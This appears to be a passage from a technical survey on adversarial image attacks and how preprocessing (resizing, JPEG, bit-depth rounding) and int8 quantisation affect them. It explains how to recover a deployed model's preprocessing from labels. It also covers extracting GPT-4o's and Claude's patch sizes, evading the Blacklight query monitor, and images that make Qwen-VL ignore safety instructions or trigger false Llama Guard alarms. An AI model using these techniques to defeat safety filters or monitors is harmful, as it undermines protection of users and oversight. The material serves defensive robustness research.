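The norm of this change is 6.3. Raising both pixels by 5 would also work, but the norm would be 7.1, and changing only the first pixel would give a norm of 6.7. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the formula puts the whole change into the pixels that the resizer reads. The formula ignores the requirement that pixel values be whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker who wants to save the result still has to clip and round it.

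This method cut HopSkipJump's average distance from 16.5 to 3.7 for nearest-neighbour resizing, from 20.6 to 4.5 for bicubic and from 25.5 to 6.0 for bilinear. The bilinear distance stays above 3.6 because each new pixel is a weighted average of up to four old pixels, so changing the new pixel by a given amount can require a change to the old pixels with up to twice the norm.

Knowing the resizer mattered more than choosing a good attack. Sign-OPT, the weakest of the three untargeted attacks tested, reached a distance of 5.8 when it accounted for nearest-neighbour resizing, far better than HopSkipJump's 16.5 without that knowledge. Extra queries did not compensate for not knowing the resizer. In a test of another attack, QEBA, with up to 50,000 queries, the distance levelled off after about 10,000, and the unaware version never matched the aware one.

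The paper's results include an exception to its claim that this method always beats an attack that does not account for the resizer. When bilinear resizing shrank pictures only from 256 to 224 pixels a side, HopSkipJump needed a change of 6.1 to the original picture with the method and 5.1 without it. With the method, the attack minimises the change to the small picture, and when the two sizes are close, a small change there can require a much larger one in the original.

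### Favouring changes that survive

Rounding and JPEG compression need another approach because they keep the picture the same size but can produce only certain images. For these, Sitawarin and colleagues run each noisy image through their own copy of the preprocessing before sending the query. When they average the noise patterns, they use the change each one makes to the preprocessed image instead of the noise they added.

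Rounding to 4 bits, for example, leaves 16 levels spaced 17 apart, including 187 and 204. A red value of 200 rounds to 204. If the random pattern adds 5, the resulting 205 also rounds to 204, so the attack records no change. If it subtracts 5, the resulting 195 rounds to 187, and the attack records a change of −17. An attack that did not account for the rounding would have recorded +5 and −5 and given them equal weight.

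The average now describes a change to the preprocessed image. The attacker converts it into a change to the original image using the gradient of a smooth approximation to the preprocessing. After the last step, the attacker searches for the image that still fools the system and is nearest to the original. The table gives the average distances for HopSkipJump, using the best settings found for each case.

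| Preprocessing | Attack unaware of it | Attack aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The resizer-aware attack by Gao and colleagues, adapted as a baseline, reached 6.4 for 4-bit rounding and 2.7 for JPEG at quality 60.

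An attacker who knows that a pipeline uses 4-bit rounding or strong JPEG compression can fool the model with a smaller change to the image than the bare model would require, probably because both steps can magnify a change. For example, lowering a pixel value from 196 to 195 lowers the 4-bit result by 17 levels on the 0–255 scale. An attacker with a copy of the preprocessing can look for values just beside a rounding threshold.

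The gains were less consistent for learned compression, in which one neural network compresses the picture and another rebuilds it. HopSkipJump's distance fell only from 25.1 to 15.8 with one system, but from 32.7 to 6.6 with another. The gain could almost disappear when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. For example, QEBA's distance on the first system fell only from 78.6 to 75.8.

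Real pipelines also apply several steps in a row. Sitawarin and colleagues tested QEBA on pictures that the system shrank from 1024 to 256 pixels, cropped to 224 and rounded to 8 bits. Knowing all three steps reduced the distance by a fifth, from 122.4 to 97.9. When nearest-neighbour resizing was the only step, knowing about it reduced the distance from 90.5 to 19.4. With JPEG at quality 60 instead of rounding, knowing the three steps reduced the distance from 283.1 to 153.7. Over a colour picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels, distances of 97.9 and 153.7 correspond to typical changes of 14 and 22 levels per value, which many people would notice. An attacker who needs a particular label and has 5,000 queries may therefore fail to hide the change on a realistic pipeline, even if they know its steps.

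### Finding the preprocessing from labels alone

All this assumes the attacker knows the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues recover it by guessing, and they check their guesses using two nearly identical images that the model labels differently.

To find such a pair, the attacker starts with any two images that the system labels differently, such as a cat and a lorry. They make a third image by taking each pixel at random from one or the other, and send it to the system. If the label is "cat", the mixture replaces the cat image, and otherwise it replaces the lorry. The two images now differ in about half as many pixels. The attacker repeats this until they differ in a single pixel, then repeatedly averages that pixel's two values, again using the label to decide which image to replace, until the values are within one level of each other. The search takes about 40 queries.

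The two images lie on either side of a decision boundary, so close to it that almost any further change will flip one of the labels. The attacker guesses how the system preprocesses pictures, for instance that it shrinks them to 256 × 256 with bilinear resizing. On their own computer, they change random pixels of both images by one level at a time and keep only the changes that leave that resizer's output unchanged. Then they send the altered pair to the system.

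If the guess is right, the model receives the same arrays as before, so both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, some of the changes reach the model and will probably flip a label. A wrong guess can pass one check by luck, so the attacker repeats the check until the chance of a wrong guess passing every time is below 1 per cent. If a wrong guess has a 50 per cent chance of failing each check, seven checks are enough.

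The team tried this on models that anyone can query through Hugging Face, a model-hosting site. Most of these models come with a description of their preprocessing, so the team could check the answers. Each row of the table covers ten models.

| What the attacker has to find | Average number of queries | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing, common settings only | 48.7 | 6.8 |
| Size of a central crop | 52.0 | 1.3 |
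| JPEG quality, 50 to 100 | 70.0 | 22.8 |
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 | 543 |

The common settings were seven sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels, with bilinear or bicubic resizing. The pair alone takes about 40 queries, and choosing among these settings adds only about ten. Finding a crop size takes few queries because each check halves the range of possible sizes, but an arbitrary resizer requires a separate check for each size and method. Even 632 queries are an eighth of the number the team then used on a single image, and the attacker needs to find the preprocessing only once.

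An attacker needs two rounds to identify a pipeline with two steps. The attacker begins by identifying the first step, treating the second as part of the model, and then uses the first step to test guesses about the second.

### What the method takes for granted

The attacker can identify the pipeline only if it is on their list of candidates. A company that resizes pictures in an unusual way, or with its own code, would force the attacker to extend the list, and every added candidate means more work.

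The preprocessing must also be idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing. This holds for resizing to a fixed size and for rounding, but not for learned compression, which alters the picture a little on every pass. The system must also accept pictures of any size, so that the attacker can send small ones, and give the same picture the same label each time. If it added random noise, the two images beside the boundary would change labels between queries, and the attacker could not tell whether a change came from a wrong guess or from the noise.

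Sitawarin and colleagues' threat model also does not include anyone monitoring the queries. Both the search for the boundary pair and the attack itself send long runs of nearly identical images, which a service can look for. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes two existing defences that do this. One compares the images sent from each account, and the other, Blacklight, compares fingerprints computed from overlapping parts of each image. The paper reports evading Blacklight with a modified attack, and warns that both defences may raise false alarms on harmless series, such as stills from a security camera. It proposes flagging accounts that send many images for which the model's two most likely labels are almost tied. The search for a boundary pair produces such images, although fifty queries may be too few to trigger an alarm.

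The finished image also has to go through the same processing as the queries. A website might compress uploaded pictures that an attacker had tested without compression. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested four black-box attacks that use the model's confidence scores. They made 150 images with each attack, aiming to make the model classify a cat as a dog, and then saved the images as JPEGs. Only between 1.3 and 18.7 per cent of the images stayed almost as effective, meaning that the model's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05.

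The attacks differ more on a looser threshold. For Panebianco and colleagues' own attack, 89 per cent of the images lost less than 0.3, compared with 27 per cent for the next best attack. They attribute this to its coarser changes, which come from blurring each estimated gradient before using it. An attacker who doesn't know the compression settings can therefore still prepare for them, although these attacks could change each value by up to 25.5 levels, three times the usual limit.

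### Counting coloured squares

Trail of Bits identified the resizers of AI assistants by asking the assistants about test patterns. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) used a counting puzzle to recover exact sizes. The puzzle relies on the square patches that an assistant's model turns into tokens. The team sent grids of six by six coloured squares and asked how many squares were along each side. If the width of a coloured square is a multiple of the patch width, every edge in the grid falls between two patches. Each patch is then a single colour, and the model often miscounts.

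Claude 3.7 did worst when the squares were 28, 42, 56, 70 or 84 pixels wide, so its patches must be 14 pixels wide. This fits with Anthropic's guide, in which each 28 × 28 pixel area counts as one token. The regular 14-pixel intervals also show that the system had not resized the grids to a fixed size, since resizing would have disrupted the pattern.

GPT-4o showed no such pattern at first. The team then placed each grid in the corner of a black picture of constant size, so that the system would scale every grid by the same factor. In pictures 448 pixels wide, the errors recurred every 14 pixels, which means that 32 patches span the picture. To find the width to which GPT-4o resizes pictures, the team resized pictures to each of four candidate widths before sending them and checked which width changed its answers least, because a picture that already has the right width is not resized again.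 The answers changed least at 512 pixels, which makes each patch 16 pixels wide.

This took about 48,000 queries for each configuration, many times more than are needed to identify a classifier's resizer. Hu and colleagues say that a sixth as many queries are enough to show the pattern, at a cost of $10 to $50. The method fails if the system crops pictures according to their content or resizes them at random. The team also tested Claude 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, but all the models tested are now several generations old.

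### Attacks that send no queries

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the image on their own model and sends the victim only the finished image. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) noticed that earlier studies had often fed such images straight into the victim model or had only resized them to fit. They applied each victim's own preprocessing instead, which for a ResNet-50 meant resizing to 256 × 256 pixels and cropping to 224 × 224.

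The test used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that every victim model classified correctly before the attack. A simple iterative attack on one ResNet-50 changed each photograph by up to 8 levels per value. On average, the victims classified 86.16 per cent of the attacked images correctly without their preprocessing and 87.79 per cent with it. Preprocessing therefore reduced the attack's success rate from 13.84 to 12.21 per cent, which undid about one success in eight.

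The effect is still much smaller than for decision-based attacks, mainly because the attacker sends no queries that preprocessing could waste. The attacker gets accurate gradients from their own model, and the victim's preprocessing can only distort the finished change. A change that fools a model with different weights also can't depend on very fine detail, so it probably tolerates some resizing. The two studies also measure different things. Sitawarin and colleagues let the change grow until it worked, so any part of it lost in preprocessing added to the size they measured, while Li and colleagues fixed the size and counted successes.

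For transfer attacks, the method matters far more than the preprocessing. The best combination that Li and colleagues found adds noise to the image while computing the attack, removes patches of the perturbation, and resizes and shifts the image at random. It lowered the victim models' average accuracy from 87.79 to 35.70 per cent with the same ResNet-50 as the attacker's model and the preprocessing in place.

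Knowing the pipeline can still help. Hu and colleagues used the sizes they had recovered to build a transfer attack on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which changed images by up to 8 levels to make the assistant name a particular wrong object. An attack that used only random crops and flips succeeded on 78.5 per cent of images for GPT-4o and 13.5 per cent for Claude. Versions built for each assistant's pipeline raised these figures to 86.5 and 18.5 per cent. Each version was also designed to fail on the other assistant, and the one for GPT-4o worked on Claude only 4.5 per cent of the time. This requirement restricted the search, so knowing the pipeline may help more than these gains indicate.

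Preprocessing matters much more when it decides which part of the picture the model receives. Face-recognition systems first run a detector that finds the face and crops the picture to it. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the exact recognition model but a different detector. They tested LowKey, a tool that alters photographs of people so that such systems can't match them. When LowKey and the system both used a detector called Centerface, every altered photograph escaped recognition. When the system used OpenCV's detector instead, only 22 per cent did. With the two detectors swapped, 92 per cent escaped, so the loss depends on which detector each side uses.

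Changing the resizing method made little difference to most of the attacks. The exception was MIM, which hardly worked when the attacker computed it through nearest-neighbour resizing, whichever method the system used.

Croft and colleagues then computed each attack over nine versions of the preprocessing at once, five with different detectors and four with different resizing. For LowKey photographs made with a detector called MTCNN, the success rate against OpenCV's detector rose from 66 to 90 per cent. The five detectors came from the same software library as the systems under attack, so the result doesn't show how well the photographs would work against a detector the attacker had never tried.

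An attack can lose strength even when the attacker uses the same face detector as the target, because the detector may draw a slightly different box on the altered photograph. In a test of LowKey with MTCNN as the detector on both sides, the boxes drawn before and after the alteration overlapped by 94 per cent. That small shift raised the similarity between the altered and original faces from −0.58 to −0.30, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

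## Can compressing or coarsening images stop attacks?

Images altered to fool a model often stop working once a website saves them as JPEGs, as Panebianco and colleagues found with pictures of cats altered to be classified as dogs. This suggests that compressing every picture, or rounding its pixel values to fewer levels, before the model receives it could be a simple defence. Researchers tried both from about 2017 and reported large gains, but most of these disappeared once attackers took the defence into account. Compression still stops many attacks by people who did not expect it, and coarse rounding works well on very simple pictures. Neither protects photographs from an attacker who has prepared for it.

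### Rounding to fewer levels

Bit-depth reduction keeps fewer than the usual 8 bits for each pixel value, and so fewer than 256 levels. Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, divide the scale into bins of equal width w and replace each level with the middle of its bin:

new level = w · ⌊level / w⌋ + w/2

Three bits give 8 bins, each 32 levels wide. Level 100 lies in the bin from 96 to 127 and becomes 112. If an attacker raises it by 8, the resulting 108 also becomes 112, so the change disappears. Level 126 becomes 112 too, but raising it by 8 gives 134, which lies in the next bin and becomes 144. The same attack then moves the model's input by 32 levels, four times as far as it would without the defence.

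With a budget of 8 levels, an attacker can push the 8 highest values in a bin into the next one and the 8 lowest into the previous one, which is half of the bin's 32 values. The darkest and brightest bins have only one neighbour each, so over the whole scale the attacker can move 112 of the 256 levels, or 44 per cent, into a different bin.

Coarse rounding does not make a change smaller on average. Suppose the values in a picture are spread evenly and an attacker raises them all by 8. Outside the brightest bin, a quarter of them jump by 32 levels after rounding and the rest stay where they are, so the average rise is still 8. An attacker who knows the bins can change only the quarter that will jump, and raise each of those values just enough to reach the next bin. A value of 126, for example, needs to rise by only 2 levels instead of 8.

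### What JPEG removes

JPEG divides the strength of each wave pattern by a factor and rounds the result, so a larger factor means coarser steps. Shin and Song list a common set of factors in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*. At quality 50, the factor is 16 for the average brightness of an 8 × 8 pixel block and 99 for the finest diagonal pattern. Quality 75 halves all the factors, and quality 25 doubles them.

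The table converts these factors into pixel levels. The last column gives the largest change that JPEG removes completely, measured as a root mean square over the block. This applies when the change consists only of the finest pattern and the clean block has none of that pattern.

| JPEG quality | One step in a block's average brightness | Largest finest-pattern change removed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.4 levels | 1.2 levels |
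| 75 | 1 level | 3.1 levels |
| 50 | 2 levels | 6.2 levels |
| 25 | 4 levels | 12.4 levels |

At JPEG quality 25, changing the pixels by a typical 8 levels in the finest pattern has no effect after compression, but brightening the whole block by 8 levels shifts the block's stored average brightness by exactly two quantisation steps. JPEG therefore most weakens attacks that rely on fine detail, and an attacker who knows this can use coarser patterns.

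### The first results

*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) tested JPEG compression on small photographs and German traffic signs attacked with FGSM and with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the model's answer. On the photographs, even the lightest compression, quality 100, made DeepFool much less effective. Stronger compression helped up to a point, after which the error rate rose again, probably because JPEG's own distortions caused errors. The team reduced this problem by retraining models on compressed images, which they called vaccination.

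A year later, the same group built a larger system around this idea. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) combined several vaccinated models and compressed each 8 × 8 block at a quality picked at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. The group reported that their methods eliminated up to 94 per cent of black-box attacks and up to 98 per cent of attacks by people who knew the model but not the defence.

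In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five defences, including 3-bit rounding and JPEG compression at quality 75. According to their abstract, the best defence eliminated 60 per cent of grey-box and 90 per cent of black-box attacks, but these figures do not apply to rounding or JPEG. The defences they considered strongest rebuild the picture from a random selection of its pixels or from patches of clean photographs.

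In all three papers, even the best-informed attacker did not know about the defence. Some of the attacks were also unusually easy to disturb. *SHIELD*'s most striking results were against DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which stop just past the point where the model's answer changes, so simply rounding pixel values to whole levels can be enough to undo them.

Panda and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew about the rounding, and they trained their models on coarsened pictures from the start. They tested one classifier, which received only four levels per colour (2 bits), on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Without adversarial training, it got 82 per cent of clean pictures right. It still got about 79 per cent right when FGSM could change each value by 8 or 16 levels, but only about 40 per cent at 32 levels.

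This pattern is suspicious because doubling the budget from 8 to 16 levels made no difference, and the collapse came at 32 levels, exactly half the width of a 2-bit bin. This would happen if the attack started from pictures that were already coarse. Every value would then lie in the middle of its bin, where a change smaller than 32 levels has no effect. An attacker who starts from the original photograph will find many values close to the edge of a bin. FGSM is also a weak test because it takes a single step, and Panda and colleagues say that resisting multi-step attacks requires adversarial training.

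### Gradient masking

Rounding also deprives attackers of usable gradients, so following the gradient gives no direction for changing the pixels. With 3-bit rounding, the gradient is zero at level 126, as it is at almost every other level, even though raising the pixel by 2 levels would change the model's input by 32.

Denying attackers usable gradients is gradient masking, since the adversarial examples still exist. Guo and colleagues counted the lack of usable gradients among the strengths of their best defences, and Das and colleagues made a similar point about JPEG.

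An attacker can get round the problem with approximate gradients. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes one such method, backward pass differentiable approximation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attack uses the real preprocessing to get the model's answer, but a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. The simplest substitute leaves the values unrounded, like the straight-through estimator in MetaCloak-JPEG. The attack can then keep pushing a pixel in the direction the gradient gives until it rounds to a different value.

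Shin and Song did the same for JPEG with a closer approximation. JPEG's other steps already have usable gradients, so they only had to replace the rounding. If r is the nearest integer to x, their function is

smooth(x) = r + (x − r)³

For a pattern strength of 2.4 after division, ordinary rounding gives 2 and this function gives 2.064. Its slope is 0.48 at 2.4 but only 0.03 at 2.1. The gradient is therefore largest for pattern strengths close to a rounding threshold, which also need the smallest change to cross it.

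They tested the method on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack could change each value by up to 7 levels and had to make the model predict a particular wrong label. The table gives its success rates, measured with a real JPEG encoder.

| Attack prepared for | No JPEG (%) | Quality 75 (%) | Quality 50 (%) | Quality 25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
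| Quality 25 only | 1.3 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 64.5 |
| All four cases | 97.2 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 69.1 |

With JPEG at quality 25, the unprepared attack in the top row fooled the model with only one photograph. The prepared attack succeeded on 69.1 per cent of the same photographs, and on 82.9 per cent with a budget of 9 levels. A tester who used only the unprepared attack would therefore wrongly conclude that this compression stops practically everything. The paper describes the rise to 69.1 per cent as a 691-fold increase, but the factor is that large only because the unprepared attack succeeded just once.

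Designing an attack for just one JPEG quality setting works badly, since the attack made for quality 25 nearly always failed when JPEG wasn't applied. Designing it for several settings at once solves this, so the attacker doesn't need to know the exact one. The same approach might work against the random qualities in *SHIELD*, although Shin and Song did not test this.

JPEG compression also lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean pictures, from 70.7 per cent to 66.3 per cent at quality 75 and to 60.2 per cent at quality 25.

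### When coarse rounding can work

Chen and colleagues tested coarse rounding on five image datasets against attackers who knew about it. The table gives their results for models trained on ordinary images. The attack used many small steps, except on ImageNet, where it used one.

| Images | Budget in levels | Values kept per channel | Clean accuracy, before and after rounding (%) | Accuracy under attack, before and after rounding (%) |
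|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 76.5 | 2 | 99.17, 98.76 | 0.00, 75.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 25.5 | 2 | 91.18, 77.18 | 0.00, 38.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 8 | 95.01, 83.66 | 4.20, 9.12 |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 8 | 97.35, 95.06 | 7.83, 18.28 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 8 | 94.50, 88.10 | 27.50, 30.80 |

On MNIST, rounding raised accuracy under attack from zero to 75 per cent with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 3-bit rounding lowered the model's clean accuracy by 11 percentage points and raised its accuracy under attack by 5, even though the attacker could change each value by only 2 levels. The accuracies under attack are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them.

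MNIST is different because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. When pixels are rounded to black or white, the threshold is 127.5, so an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 76.5 levels can't turn a black pixel white. In the median image, the attacker can flip only about 47 of the 784 pixels.

Chen and colleagues also prove a condition under which coarse rounding must help. Suppose that every pixel in a set of images is a slightly altered copy of one of a few true colours, which lie just over 160 levels apart. Natural variation moves a pixel at most 20 levels from its true colour, and the defender has estimated each true colour to within 10 levels. If an attack then moves a pixel by up to 50 levels, its total distance from the correct estimate is at most

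20 + 50 + 10 = 80 levels

This is less than half the distance between the true colours, so the pixel still rounds to the correct estimate. The attack doesn't change what the model receives, and the only errors are those the defender introduces, of up to 10 levels. A model that tolerates those errors can withstand attacks five times as large.

Colours in photographs do not fall into clearly separated groups. The CIFAR-10 training pictures contain about 4 million different colours, with no clear gaps between groups of them. Keeping only a few colours merges shades that the model needs to tell apart, but keeping many lets an attacker push pixels across the boundaries between colours with small changes. Choosing up to 500 colours to suit each set of images helped little on complex pictures. With 300 colours, an attacker could turn the median CIFAR-10 picture into about 300²⁷⁶ different coarse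 versions.

When few pixels can cross an edge, a computer can check every version of the image that an attacker could produce. If the model classifies them all correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. Chen and colleagues proved this for 96.43 per cent of 10,000 MNIST digits at a budget of 25.5 levels, but for only 4.31 per cent at 76.5 levels. At the larger budget, the model made a mistake on 0.02 per cent and the rest had too many versions to check, so the low figure doesn't show that the defence is weak.

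For photographs, adversarial training protected accuracy much better than coarse rounding did. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model using all 256 pixel levels kept 45.50 per cent accuracy against changes of up to 8 levels, four times the budget in the table. Adding 3-bit rounding raised this to only 46.80 per cent.

Retraining on coarse pictures helped the ordinary CIFAR-10 model more. With two values per channel, it scored 80.38 per cent on clean pictures and 46.44 per cent against changes of 2 levels. The second score is far below the 79 per cent that Panda and colleagues reported against changes of 16 levels, with four values per channel. The networks differ, but the gap is so large that Panda and colleagues' use of a single-step attack probably explains most of it.

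### Attacks from 2026 that ignored compression

Recent papers on multimodal models often include a short test in which the researchers compress or blur their finished attack images, and the results vary widely.

In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) computed an image that makes Qwen-VL, an open-weight model from 2023, answer harmful requests. The image reduces the weight the model gives to the start of its prompt, where safety instructions usually appear. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photographs so that Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's safety filter, flagged them as unsafe. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that locate where to click in a screenshot.

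| Attack | Preprocessing | Success without it (%) | Success with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from Qwen-VL | JPEG, quality 90 | 92 | 6 |
| | JPEG, quality 50 | 92 | 6 |
| | Light blur | 92 | 9 |
| | Random noise of about 5 levels | 92 | 91 |
| False alarms from Llama Guard 3 Vision | JPEG, quality 75 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| | Gaussian blur | 78.4 | 67.0 |
| | Averaging neighbouring pixels | 78.4 | 61.4 |
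| Any wrong click (two models) | JPEG or blur | 75.1 and 72.9 | 13.1 to 20.9 |
| A click the attacker chose (two models) | JPEG or blur | 44.9 and 62.7 | 2.3 to 4.6 |

Compression strength can't explain the spread, because quality 90 is gentler than quality 75 yet had a much larger effect. The perturbation budget can't explain it either. The attack on Llama Guard could change each value by only 8 levels, while *MissClick* allowed 16, also the default in *Seeing No Evil*.

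The kind of disturbance seems to matter more than its size. JPEG at quality 90 typically changes a pixel's brightness by 3.9 levels, assuming its rounding errors are spread evenly within each step. The random noise made a larger change but hardly affected the attack on Qwen-VL. Noise leaves the attacker's pattern in place, whereas JPEG removes its finest parts and usually halves its colour resolution. Shrinking the image by a tenth and enlarging it again also cut the success rate, to 10 per cent. This image probably relied on fine detail in exact positions.

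The attack on Llama Guard may rely on coarser patterns. It makes a photograph resemble many unsafe pictures in the filter's internal representation, so the change has to reproduce what those pictures share rather than the details of any one of them. Shi and colleagues conclude from their tests that the effect does not come from fine detail alone. Confirming this would require measuring how much of each attack's change lies in fine patterns.

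How well preprocessing works also depends on the attacker's goal. In *MissClick*, about a fifth to a quarter of the attacks that only had to cause a wrong click still worked after preprocessing, compared with less than a tenth of those that had to hit a chosen target. The safety filter is easier to attack because it has only two possible verdicts. Preprocessing itself may have caused some of the remaining wrong clicks in *MissClick*, since it lowered the models' accuracy on clean screenshots by up to 4.95 percentage points.

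Chance could also have affected the Qwen-VL figures, because they come from one image tested with 100 harmful requests. Another image made by the same method might have survived compression better or worse. The Llama Guard test used 100 different photographs.

None of these figures comes from an adaptive attack, because all three teams computed their images without compression and compressed them afterwards. Ran and Zhao call their own test non-adaptive. The figures are therefore lower limits on what a prepared attacker could achieve. In Shin and Song's experiments, the success rate at quality 25 rose from 0.1 to 69.1 per cent once the attacker prepared for JPEG, so the 6 per cent for Qwen-VL could be far too low. All three attacks already use the model's gradients, so adding a smooth version of JPEG would take only a small change to the code.

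A company may still want to compress uploads, since this takes little compute and stops some attackers who have not prepared for it. But it should test its model against attacks that account for the compression, and weigh the loss of accuracy on clean pictures against the benefit.

### Photographs altered to protect their owners

People sometimes alter their own photographs to protect themselves. LowKey protects photographs against face recognition, and MetaCloak-JPEG protects them against deepfakes. Many platforms shrink and re-encode uploaded photographs to save space, which can also remove the protection. When resizing averages neighbouring pixels, it cancels out small variations in their values, and JPEG compression rounds others away.

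The owner faces the same problem as an attacker who doesn't know the pipeline. But an attacker can query a service and try again after a failure, while the owner has to choose the change to the photograph before uploading it, usually without knowing which size and quality the platform will use, and may never find out whether it worked. Anyone who downloads the photograph can also compress, blur or resize it again on purpose.

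Owners can design protective changes to their photographs to withstand compression, using the same methods as attackers, as MetaCloak-JPEG does. In Shin and Song's tests, designing an attack for several quality settings raised its success rate at quality 75 from 9.6 to 90.5 per cent. That result may not carry over to protective changes, because Shin and Song fooled a fixed classifier that they could examine, while a photograph's owner has to disrupt someone else's system, which may not exist yet.

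A more basic difficulty is that JPEG discards the details people are least likely to notice, which are also the best places to hide a protective change. For the change to survive strong compression, the owner has to put more of it into coarser patterns, which are easier to see and may spoil the photograph.

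## What changes when the model itself runs in 8-bit integers?

Preprocessing changes the array a model receives, while converting the model's weights and activations to integers changes what it does with that array. The original and converted versions can therefore give different answers to the same input. An attack computed on one may fail on the other, and an attacker can look for images that fool only the converted version running on people's phones. A dishonest supplier can also train a model that behaves well until a customer converts it.

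### How rounding moves a decision boundary

Take a toy model that looks at two pixels, a and b, and answers "cat" when 0.300a − 0.298b is above zero. Suppose the converter stores weights from −0.5 to 0.5 as integers from −127 to 127, so that one step is 0.5 / 127 = 0.00394. The first weight becomes 76.2 steps and the second 75.7, and both round to 76. The converted model therefore answers "cat" only when a is larger than b. With a at level 199 and b at level 200, the two versions disagree:

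0.300 × 199 − 0.298 × 200 = 0.1 (cat)

76 × 199 − 76 × 200 = −76 (not cat)

Rounding has moved the decision boundary slightly, and this picture lies between the old boundary and the new one. Most pictures lie far from both and keep their label. A real model has millions of weights, and rounding its activations adds further small errors at every layer, so its boundary shifts by different amounts in different places.

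In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) converted three classifiers to int8 and counted how many of 30,000 ImageNet photographs the int8 versions classified differently from the originals.

| Model | Right only in floating point | Right only in int8 | Net loss | Share of photographs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1,510 | 925 | 585 | 8.1% |
| MobileNet | 1,199 | 677 | 522 | 6.3% |
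| DenseNet121 | 1,567 | 816 | 751 | 7.9% |

Accuracy fell by about two percentage points, but the share of photographs counted as changed was three to four times as large. That count leaves out photographs that both versions got wrong in different ways.

### Do attacks transfer between precisions?

Many attackers can get hold of a full-precision model more easily than the integer version on a device. Researchers disagree about how well an attack computed on one works on the other.

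*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) concluded that attacks transfer poorly. The researchers trained one full-precision network on CIFAR-10 and others with 1 to 4 bits per value. They then attacked the full-precision network with changes of up to 7.65 levels and tested the others on the resulting images. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

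| Model | No attack (%) | FGSM (%) | BIM (%) | BIM, only weights quantised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, source of the attack | 89 | 12 | 7 | – |
| 4 bits | 88 | 40 | 26 | 27 |
| 3 bits | 88 | 40 | 38 | 29 |
| 2 bits | 87 | 41 | 32 | 33 |
| 1 bit | 79 | 58 | 64 | 28 |

They give two explanations. The first is a value shift: if the attack moves an activation from 0.30 to 0.34 and the quantised model rounds both to the same number, the effect disappears. The second is that the models' gradients point in different directions. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for right angles, and found values close to 0. A small change that does the most damage to one model should therefore do little to another.

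The table only partly supports these explanations. FGSM transferred equally well to 4-bit and 2-bit models, but it should have transferred better to the 4-bit ones if the value shift were the main cause. Coarse activations clearly matter at 1 bit, where accuracy under BIM was 64 per cent with everything quantised and 28 per cent with only the weights quantised. Above 1 bit, the cause may be that Bernhard and colleagues trained each network separately. Two full-precision networks trained separately can also have very different gradients, and the study did not include a second full-precision network for comparison.

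In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about int8 models on microcontrollers. Their attacker sends 50,000 pictures to the device, records the labels and trains a full-precision surrogate model to imitate the target. The queries take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip. The surrogates for a CIFAR-10 classifier agreed with it on 82 to 84 per cent of pictures. The attacker then uses the surrogate to compute changes of up to 8 levels. Changes computed with PGD reduced the int8 classifier's accuracy from 85.3 to 38.0 per cent and its full-precision version's accuracy from 84.8 to 40.2 per cent.

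The two studies got similar results but drew different conclusions because they made different comparisons. BIM left Bernhard and colleagues' 2- to 4-bit models with 26 to 38 per cent accuracy, and PGD left Huckelberry and colleagues' int8 classifier with 38 per cent. Bernhard and colleagues compared each target with the network on which they had computed the attack, where an attack nearly always does best. Huckelberry and colleagues computed their attack on a separate surrogate and compared two targets with each other. The attack had already weakened in the transfer from the surrogate, and int8 conversion did not weaken it further.

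Attacks transfer only partly even between closely related models. Hao and colleagues made each int8 model from the original's weights, with a little further training. PGD computed on the int8 model fooled it on more than 98 per cent of images. On 30 to 51 per cent of all images, depending on the model, the attack fooled the int8 model but not the original, so it fooled both on about half to two thirds of images.

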